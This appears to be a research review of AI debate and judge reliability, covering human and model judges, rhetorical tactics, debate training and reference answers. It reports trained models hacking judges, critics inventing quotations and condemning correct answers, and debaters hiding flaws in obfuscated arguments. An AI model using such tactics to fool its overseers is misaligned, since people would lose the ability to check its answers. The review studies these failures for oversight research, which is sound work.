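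Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements that fitted the general ones. In this example, the specific statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. After three rounds of debate or consultancy, participants chose between the specific statements again.

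Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The final accuracies differed by about 9 points, which could also easily be due to chance with groups of 92 and 80 people.

How often people changed their minds in each direction depends less on the starting point. These counts follow from the percentages in the paper.

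| Protocol | Right at first, then wrong | Wrong at first, then right |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |

Consultancy moved people from right answers to wrong ones about as often as from wrong to right. Debate corrected wrong answers about as often as consultancy did, but people rarely gave up a correct answer after a debate. The mainstream judges in Rahman and colleagues' study showed almost the same pattern. Of those who began with the right answer, 36% gave it up in consultancy and 13% in debate. Of those who began with the wrong answer, 42% corrected it in consultancy and 43% in debate.

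Debate therefore helped these judges mainly by letting them keep correct answers. In consultancy, a judge who starts out right faces a consultant arguing for the other side about half the time, with nobody to defend the judge's view, whereas in a debate someone always defends it. This helps more against persuasive wrong answers that the judge already doubts than against those the judge already believes.

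After debate, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people who began with the wrong general belief, though most of them still chose the wrong specific statement. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among those who began with the right general belief. Neither increase was statistically significant on its own.

The researchers also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a related question. After the debate about the flight ban, for example, someone might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The researchers see this as a sign that the benefit carried over, but 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing (95% interval 49% to 67%).

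Even after a debate, these judges were much less accurate than those in the experiments with stories, who reached 84% and 88%. One likely reason is that they had no tool-verified quotations. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side said Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that you can't ban something that "doesn't functionally exist". Participants weren't allowed to look anything up, so they had to decide which side sounded more believable.

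Among people who read a debate, those who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole group. A developer could raise accuracy by keeping only the confident verdicts, but would have to discard many others. At a confidence threshold of 85%, accuracy was 75% and only 28% of the verdicts remained.

All of these comparisons with debate used assigned consultancy, so none tested people who heard a strong model defend the answer it had chosen. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model than the debaters, got 85% of the October questions right before reading any arguments. A person who asked it and believed its answer would have been far more accurate than the people who read debates, at least while the model was honest. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how to protect people from a misleading adviser than about how to get a correct answer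 most quickly today.

### Do model judges benefit in the same way?

The same debates helped GPT-5.2 but not Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 also did worse after consultancy, with no clear difference between the two protocols. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%, about the level of guessing, after it read debates.

Claude Sonnet 4 was still a better judge than people were, answering correctly 79% of the time after a debate, compared with 58% for people. The larger models' training data probably included most of these facts, so the debaters could add little new information.

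To make the models start with wrong answers as often as people did, the researchers instructed them to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, as if the model partly deferred to the consultant. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with a false one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same kinds of belief, improved overall after debate. Models with assigned beliefs are a doubtful stand-in for people because the researchers had told them both to keep their perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

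### Voting and discussion

The researchers also looked at whether groups did better than individuals. To test voting, they took participants who had separately read the same debate, sorted them into 72 groups of three without having them meet, and counted each group's votes before and after the debate.

| Method | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
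| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Accuracy improved significantly with both kinds of voting (p = 0.028). Weighted voting had the highest accuracy in the human experiments, but its lead over a simple majority came from only two of the 72 groups. Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. In the three conditions where people answered the same question again after a debate, individuals were right about 59% of the time. If three such people voted independently, their majority would be right about 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% observed.

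After reading the debate, some participants discussed it for 3 to 10 minutes in a chat room with one to three others and a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy stayed the same, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Other participants talked to two models that argued for opposite statements, and their small gain in accuracy could be due to chance. A developer with several human judges would lose little by collecting their verdicts separately.

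Panels of model judges gained less. The accuracy of votes by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs rose only from 51% to 54%, which was not significant, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Making three copies agree on one answer lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of copies, outvoted judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong, which probably means that copies share errors or yield to the majority. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven drawn from different models, but those judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the mix of models may not be the reason.

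### Can rhetoric still win a debate?

Debate can make people more accurate on average and still leave them open to manipulation. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and another an innocent suspect. The judges, who hadn't read the story, decided who was guilty after six speeches.

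The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgment:

- Anchoring, where early information has too much influence on a later judgment.
- Verbosity, where people take a longer argument for a better one.
- Overlooked fallacies, where people accept faulty reasoning such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon, where technical language makes a speaker seem more expert.

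They applied each tactic to the true accusation in some debates and to the false one in others. They made two versions of each combination and included one unaltered debate per story, for a total of 68 debates. After exclusions, there were 369 participants, who each judged one debate and were offered a bonus for naming the culprit.

On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), so a side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59% of them. Switching the tactic from one side to the other moved verdicts twice as much, by about 17 points.

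Liu and colleagues estimated effects of 7.1 to 11.1 points for the individual tactics. None was statistically significant on its own, because only some participants saw each one, and the study provides no evidence that one tactic works better than another. Verbosity had the largest estimate, but the longer versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so some judges may have responded to that reason rather than to the length.

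The study's design may have made the tactics look more effective than they would be in an ordinary debate. The researchers tested each rewritten debate on six model judges before showing it to people. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise they generated it again. People therefore saw only debates whose tactics had already worked on at least one model.

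The other side's speeches also stayed the same as in the unaltered debate, so the opponent never replied to the new wording and couldn't point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. The experiment shows that unanswered rhetoric sways people even when they also see an opposing case, but it didn't test whether an opponent who noticed the tactic could have undone the effect.

Only 30% of people correctly identified which side was using a tactic. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so warning judges might help. But the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and people may have been quicker to see bias in the side they had already rejected.

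The study also reports that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Because the order was fixed within each story, this compares two stories with two others. The gap could reflect differences in how hard the mysteries were rather than an effect of speaking order.

Judges who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't. The researchers suggest directing judges towards such evidence, or giving them a checklist. They haven't tested either, and the cases with clear physical evidence may just have been easier.

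### What the two October studies have in common

The first result compares people's answers before and after a debate in which both sides had the same instructions, while the second compares debates with each other after giving one side an extra tactic. Liu and colleagues didn't ask judges for a verdict before the debate and had no consultancy condition, so their result can't show that debate made judges worse or that a lone consultant would have been less dangerous. A consultant could use the same tactics with nobody presenting the other case.

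Together, the studies suggest that debate protects human judges, but only to a limited extent. If a dishonest debater gained 8.6 points in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, accuracy after debate would fall from 70% to about 61.5%, close to the 60% they measured after ordinary consultancy. This estimate is rough because the claims and judges were different, and it assumes that the honest side didn't use the tactics too. If both sides used them, the effects might cancel out, but no debate in the study tested that.

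It is still unclear how training would affect such tactics. Liu and colleagues told their models which tactics to use, and the October debates on scientific topics used Claude Opus 4.5 without further training. Michael and colleagues' debaters practised against human judges and competed on a leaderboard, but the team acknowledged that they may have missed the strongest dishonest strategies. None of these experiments trained a model at length against human judges.

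Such training would need a very large number of verdicts. Michael and colleagues collected 413 between February and August 2023. In Wang's experiments with model judges, a run of 150 training steps needed 9,600 verdicts, 64 per step.

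## Does debate still protect the judge when models are trained to win?

Training by debate rewards models for winning, and a debater can win either by exposing a real error or by exploiting a weakness in the judge. A critic gains by pointing out mistakes that a lone judge would miss, but it gains just as much by talking the judge out of a correct answer. Training could therefore lead a judge that used to accept too many wrong answers to reject too many correct ones instead, and tests on fixed models can't show whether this will happen.

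Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to win but assigned them the answers to defend, so the models could only learn to argue better. In two 2026 experiments, researchers trained models that write their own answers and measured whether those answers improved.

### A proposer and a critic that train together

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The trained model wrote a solution as proposer, then read that solution and wrote a short critique as critic. It could reason privately in both roles. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.

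The proposer's reward was its share of those votes, r, and the critic's was 1 − r, so each side could gain only what the other lost.

The team compared this with training on a single judge that saw no critique and with training on an answer checker. The checker used the correct answers, which the judge never saw, so training on it gave an estimate of the best achievable result. The team measured accuracy on problems held out of training.

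| Training reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Answer checker | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The team expressed debate's benefit as a share of the gap between the single judge and the answer checker:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

Replacing the single judge with a debate therefore brought a little under half the gain that the correct answers would have. This share is uncertain because it is one small difference divided by another. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the share would be only about 23%.

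Comparing peak accuracy also makes the single judge look better than it would be in practice, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Under the single judge, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Under debate, training for too long did little harm. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers also lasted much longer under debate, while it fell steadily under the single judge.

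Without a critic, the model learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or an imagined opponent, as in the 128 answer to the letter-typing problem. Such remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The model trained by debate didn't start writing such remarks, although it still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

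Debate may have been stable partly because its training changed the model more slowly. To keep the two roles stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Debate's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held, which left plenty of time for judge hacking to appear. Ruling out slower training as an explanation would still require a single-judge run at the lower learning rate.

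The transcripts do show the critic helping as intended. One problem asked for the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. The proposer assumed that the first sum could be as low as about 3.62, which gave a product of about 15.86. The critic replied that no positive numbers produce that sum. The judge checked this and rejected the answer, even though it was close to the true minimum of about 15.97. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the claim.

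### Why the judge's reward looked healthy

Developers often check for overfitting by comparing a model's reward on training problems with its reward on new ones. The comparison with the answer checker also showed that this test can mislead. The gap between the two rewards was much larger under the answer checker than under either the single judge or debate, so training with the single judge appeared to overfit less than training with correct answers.

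Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge on one problem will often fool it on others, while a mathematical skill may help with only a few. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, the gap between training and test performance widened a lot under the answer checker but only a little under the single judge. A small gap can therefore mean that the model has learned a trick that works across many problems. Checking for judge hacking requires some problems with known answers.

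### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. One critique still helped, but the weakened judge deteriorated faster than the standard judge had. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed the decline to about the standard judge's rate with one critique, though the weakened judge started lower. The model's accuracy was nearly as high as in those standard-judge runs.

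In preliminary tests with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal didn't help. Elasky and colleagues had also found that later speeches added nothing, but they hadn't trained their models. Together, the results suggest that longer exchanges are worth using mainly when the judge can't check much by itself. The comparison is slightly confounded because adding a rebuttal also reduces the share of training devoted to solutions from a half to a third.

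The debates that produced this improvement were not very honest. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. In its rebuttals, the proposer used capital letters and accused the critic in turn. The judge still focused more on the mathematics with the rebuttals than without them.

In another test, the team told the proposer to write convincing wrong answers. At first it did, though it sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training it learned to ignore the instruction, because correct answers won more votes, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The team calls this a mild test. A model that has learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one that has only been told to deceive.

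### Comparing two solutions made things worse

Showing the judge two solutions and asking which is better gives it a second view with less compute than a debate. Kenton and colleagues gave the preferred solution a reward of 1 and the other 0. The model hacked this judge faster than the one that saw a single solution, even though seeing a correct solution was meant to make the errors in a wrong one easier to spot.

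The likely reason is that both solutions are often right or both wrong. If a model is right with probability p on a given problem, two independent attempts are equally correct with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If a model is right 70% of the time overall, at least 58% of its answer pairs will be both right or both wrong. The judge must still choose a winner, so the difference in reward for these pairs comes entirely from something other than correctness, such as style. A critic avoids this problem because it attacks the solution instead of offering a more attractive one.

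The team also asked the proposer to write its solutions as short numbered steps to make them easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than it had with the single judge and then fell faster. The team suspects that following the format left the model less capacity for the mathematics.

### Why the critic needs a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge's tendency to believe longer arguments. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques that exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words, and the main results depend on these limits. They think that without such limits, training by debate will usually end with models hacking the judge.

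The limits may leave too little room to explain a subtle error, which could take more than 150 words. They also don't make the critic honest. The standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, because its reward of 1 − r favoured only rejections. A prompt that openly asked it to argue against the solution led to the same behaviour.

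In two further runs, the team trained only the critic, using known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict. These results suggest that the critic was better at identifying the correct verdict than at convincing the judge of it. A judge whose verdicts are noisy or slow to change may therefore limit what any critic can achieve.

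### A critic that attacked every answer

Another 2026 experiment shows what can happen when the critic gains an advantage. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as the judge. In the shorter version, the judge ruled after one critique. In the longer one, the proposer replied and the critic spoke last.

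The proposals became more accurate in both versions, ending up between a model trained on the judge alone and one trained on the correct answers. But when a copy of Qwen3 served as the judge, all the methods did about equally well, probably because this judge could already classify nearly every solution correctly.

The weaker judge got much worse in the longer version. After about 50 training steps, it began rejecting far more correct proposals, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. The critic called sound solutions incomplete or said they fell short of a proof. Sometimes it agreed that a proposal was correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge got worse in the same way, but more slowly.

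The results come from one random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the single-judge ones. Accuracy under the single judge also kept rising, so the experiment doesn't test whether debate prevents the kind of collapse Kenton and colleagues saw.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies partly to the easier problems, most of which the Qwen3 model could solve and judge from the start. The other researchers had limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The word limits probably mattered too, since Kenton and colleagues' critic came to dominate when its output had no length limit.

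### Does a harsh judge matter if only the proposal is used?

Developers might train a model by debate and then use only its proposals. The researchers who saw the spurious attacks raised the possibility that a harsh judge is acceptable in this case. Their training method compares several proposals for the same problem, so a low average reward does no harm as long as correct proposals earn more than wrong ones. The average difference is

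(1 − false negative rate) − false positive rate

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct proposals and 40% of wrong ones, so correct proposals earn 0.50 more reward on average than wrong ones. Later, the critic's arguments lead the judge to accept only 30% of correct proposals and 2% of wrong ones. If 80% of proposals are correct, the judge's accuracy has dropped from 84% to about 44%, but correct proposals still earn 0.28 more. Training still favors correct proposals, but less strongly. It would stop teaching the model anything useful only if the judge accepted correct and wrong proposals equally often, for example by rejecting everything.

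Kenton and colleagues saw this in one run, where they told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often believed it, yet the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debates with that judge.

So a fall in judge accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the proposals are getting worse. If the main concern is persuasive wrong answers, rejecting too many answers is also safer than accepting too many. But the judge's verdicts would no longer be useful as labels, and users couldn't rely on the critic for an honest second opinion. Kenton and colleagues also use the same model as proposer and critic, so training the critic to bluff changes the model that writes the answers. They leave the more general effect of debate training on deception to future work.

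### Does the critic need training at all?

If training teaches the critic to make false accusations, developers might prefer to leave it untrained. Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on scalable oversight, examined this in 2026 using best-of-N as a stand-in for training. Its test used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical statements to prove in the formal language Lean).

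For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique. This makes a tree of more than 50,000 texts per question and costs about $500. A weaker judge, usually a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model, was asked at the end of every branch whether the solution was correct, and its probability of answering "yes" was the score.

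The team could then strengthen either side without generating anything new. If the solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N) by the judge's score, a best-of-n proposer picks the one with rank i with probability

(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ

The critic first favours the critiques that lower the judge's score the most. The proposer then favours the solutions with the highest average scores after those critiques. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of selection when n = 1 and about 18% when n = 10.

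Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming problems raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of chosen programs that were correct. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points, so a weak judge isn't always harmful. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

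A longer transcript also uses more computation, so the team gave lone proposers a larger thinking budget as a control. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but extra thinking helped more than debate on the Lean proofs.

Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, rather than a random one, made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped mainly when the team averaged the judge's scores over them. Picking the most damaging one added very little, except possibly on programming problems with rebuttals. The experiment had so few questions that it could have missed a small benefit.

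One programming transcript suggests why harsher critiques may not be better. The program was meant to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. Two critiques tested it on a centre with two neighbours, where it returned 6. The first critique gave the right value as 6 too but called the match accidental, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The second gave the right value as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the right value is 5, because the first step reaches one neighbour and reaching the other takes four more on average. The program was wrong, but the judge had apparently followed whichever figure the critic supplied.

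Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary runs, debates with a frozen critic did no better than the single judge, and they consider it essential to train both sides together. The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-N only selects among answers the model already writes, one question at a time. It can't discover a habit that works on every question, such as imitating the judge, so it doesn't need a critic that can adapt to one. A proposer in full training changes over thousands of attempts, and a fixed critic might not keep up with those changes.

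### Errors that neither side can find

In the cases so far, a skilled enough critic could have found the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments for which this isn't true. When people debated physics questions, the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

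Irving and colleagues' prime-counting example doesn't show the difficulty, because Bob always knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted. Suppose instead that Alice claims a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number has factors but doesn't reveal them. Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and that could take any computer impractically long. If he guesses wrong, Alice splits the range he chose into smaller ones and defends a true claim.

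The judge can't side with a critic just because the critic says a long argument must have a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct argument. If a false argument has 1,000 steps and only one is wrong, checking one step at random will miss the error 999 times out of 1,000.

Barnes and Christiano also described a method for building such arguments. The dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that would be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Since the debater doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, a model could learn this method without planning a specific lie. It is still unclear whether the method works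 for most false claims.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims. The estimator says how likely each is to be true, and how likely the various combinations are. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. At that last step, the prover earns

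s × (z − p)

where p is the estimator's probability, z is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not, and s is 1 if the prover called the probability too low and −1 if it called it too high. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. At earlier steps, z comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so the estimator pays for contradicting itself. The prover also earns a reward at the start for giving an answer that the estimator considers likely.

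Suppose the prover's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and give all ten together a zero chance of being true. If the prover picks one subclaim and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The estimator can therefore reject the argument without finding the error, and the prover can't exploit this because it can't find the error either.

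The design can also work against an honest prover. If all ten subclaims are true, the estimator can still insist that one is false. The honest prover gains only 0.1 by correcting this error, even though the estimator was completely wrong about the conclusion. The honest prover's advantage shrinks again with every further step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being switched from its true value. If the conclusion requires ten subclaims to all be true, ρ is 10. If it follows the majority of many studies, and two thirds of them support it, ρ is only 4, however many studies there are. This is because a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong to remove the majority.

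In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover with a stable argument provably wins on average against any estimator. For every dishonest prover, there is also provably an estimator that can limit the prover's winnings without needing vastly more computation. The second guarantee doesn't require stability, so the protocol is meant to reject some true arguments rather than accept obfuscated ones. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

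Many honest arguments would fail the test. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about individual steps before the honest side could win, and one mistake among many steps could ruin the argument. One mistake can also ruin a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and using their protocol for questions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

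The theorem also shows only that a good estimator exists, not that training will find it. The proof constructs the estimator by using the correct answers to improve it step by step, and a developer would not have those answers. The computation allowed for the estimator also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per step, and this factor is more than a billion for ten subclaims.

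### A first attempt at training the estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both players, an estimator and a prover, on questions from the QuALITY reading test, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the estimator on examples to give accurate probabilities and the prover with reinforcement learning. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash decided which subclaims were true, in place of the human judge.

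| What the theory assumes | What Guan and Hou observed |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities | Its errors fluctuated without steady improvement |
| Subclaims support the claim above them | Subclaims drifted away from the original claim |
| The prover learns to exploit the estimator's mistakes | The prover barely changed, and its reward stayed near or below zero |
| The final verdicts are reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

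Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't automatically lead to behaviour that a model can learn, and that the problem isn't just a lack of scale. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for the second is weak. In one sample debate, the 3-billion-parameter estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it could read the passage. With the smallest model, the prover was also updated only once every five iterations for at most 100 iterations, or about 20 times in total.

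The experiment therefore shows that small models struggle to play the game, but it gives little evidence of what a capable prover would do after learning to win. Guan and Hou kept the debates short and acknowledge that they never tested obfuscated arguments. The 2026 mathematics experiments don't test them either, because a competition solution is short enough for a critic to examine every step.

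## Does a reference answer stop a judge from accepting convincing errors?

Debate helps a judge find the error in a solution. A reference answer can make finding it unnecessary, because the judge checks whether the solution matches the reference instead of working out whether it is right. A fluent argument is therefore less likely to sway the judge.

Comparing an answer with a reference also takes less ability than solving the problem. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models with a reference could grade answers accurately even on questions they had answered wrongly. But the judge depends on the reference, which may be wrong, incomplete or only one of many good answers.

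### The same judges with and without a reference

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, compared three judges on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what median efficiency a group of devices had. They calculated the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six systems built on a small Qwen3 model produced 4,530 answers, only 20.4% of which were correct.

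Each judge graded every answer three times, once with only the question and answer, once with the material the system had retrieved, and once with the correct answer and a rule for how closely an answer had to match it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, no help | With retrieved material | With reference | Correct answers rejected, no help → reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 30.7% → 2.3% |
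| Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) | 45.7% | 30.1% | 10.3% | 41.1% → 16.6% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 58.0% | 25.6% | 17.0% | 22.4% → 7.3% |

The retrieved material barely helped the strongest judge, because eight passages at most can't establish a median across hundreds of papers.

The most convincing errors came from a system that could query the database. Without help, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that only searched text. Seeing the database queries and their results lowered the figure to 26.0%, and seeing the reference answer lowered it to 0.8%.

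The weaker judges still made many mistakes even when given the correct answer. Because about four fifths of the answers were wrong, the 14-billion-parameter judge's false positive rate of 10.3% means that roughly a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. For Claude Opus 5.5, that share fell from about 38% without a reference to less than 1% with one. These are ideal conditions, since the researchers scored each judge's verdicts against the same reference it was given.

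In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer that people had labelled. The table shows accuracy for five of their twelve judges.

| Judge (parameters) | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 78.9% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 75.0% | 83.3% |
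| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 44.5% | 44.2% |

With the reference, the best judge in the table accepted at most 8.4% of wrong answers. The comparison gives only overall accuracy, but half the answers were wrong, so the share of wrong answers a judge accepted can't be more than twice its overall error rate. The smallest judge gained nothing from the reference, probably because it couldn't compare the answers with it.

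Some comparisons are difficult even for good judges. Judges tended to reject a list of values in a different order from the reference, or a formula that the model hadn't simplified. Yan and colleagues also collected 1,000 harder cases on which five strong judges had split three to two, despite having the reference. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge scored 71.8% on these cases, hardly better than the 70.9% it would have scored by rejecting every answer. That judge was one of the five used to select the cases, which lowers its score. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which wasn't one of the five, reached 87.9%.

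Training a model against a weak judge is also still risky when the judge has a reference answer. Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with several judges, all of which had reference answers. Judges that had done well on the benchmark produced clear gains, but training with weaker ones could make the model worse. The team compared the trained models' accuracy, which doesn't show whether any of them had learned to fool the judge.

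### One acceptable answer or many

In the solar cell questions, any answer that differed from the reference by more than the permitted margin was wrong, but a summary of a news article can differ from its reference in almost every sentence and still be accurate.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) studied what information a judge needs on both kinds of task. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge throughout and varied the material they showed it. They measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5.

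The first task had 500 factual questions, each with one correct answer and one with an invented claim. The judge scored 0.645 when it saw only the question and answer, 0.852 when it was also given a background text containing the facts, and 0.919 when it was given the reference answer instead of that text.

Much of the reference answer's advantage over the background text came from judges rejecting fewer correct answers (4.4%, compared with about 15%). This is partly automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference. Judges accepted 11.8% of wrong answers with the reference and 15.0% with the background text, a smaller gap that Kumar and colleagues consider the fairer comparison.

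The second task was to find sentences in news summaries that misrepresented the original article. The reference was a human-written summary of the same article.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Wrong sentences accepted | Correct sentences rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 5% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 16% | 31% | 0.769 |
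| Article and reference summary | 7% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge only the reference summary was no better than giving it nothing, and adding the summary to the article undid most of the article's benefit. The judge rejected accurate sentences because they mentioned something the summary had left out, but it didn't become more gullible. Adding the summary to the article cut the share of wrong sentences accepted from 16% to 7%, so the false positive rate alone would make the summary look helpful.

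Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. Their evidence comes from one judge and one dataset of each kind, although repeat runs gave almost the same scores. In the summary task, a second model also had to match each of the judge's complaints to a sentence.

Mathematical proofs fall between the two. A proof is either valid or not, but a theorem can have several very different proofs. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts mark 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. Six models then marked the same proofs with a reference proof, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows how far above or below the experts four of the models marked on average.

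| Judge | Neither | Reference proof | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |

A reference proof made the judges somewhat less generous, but a marking scheme reduced their generosity much more. The scheme breaks the problem into steps that earn marks and can allow for other approaches, while a reference proof shows only one approach. However, the experts had used the same schemes, which would have brought their marks closer to those of a model given the scheme.

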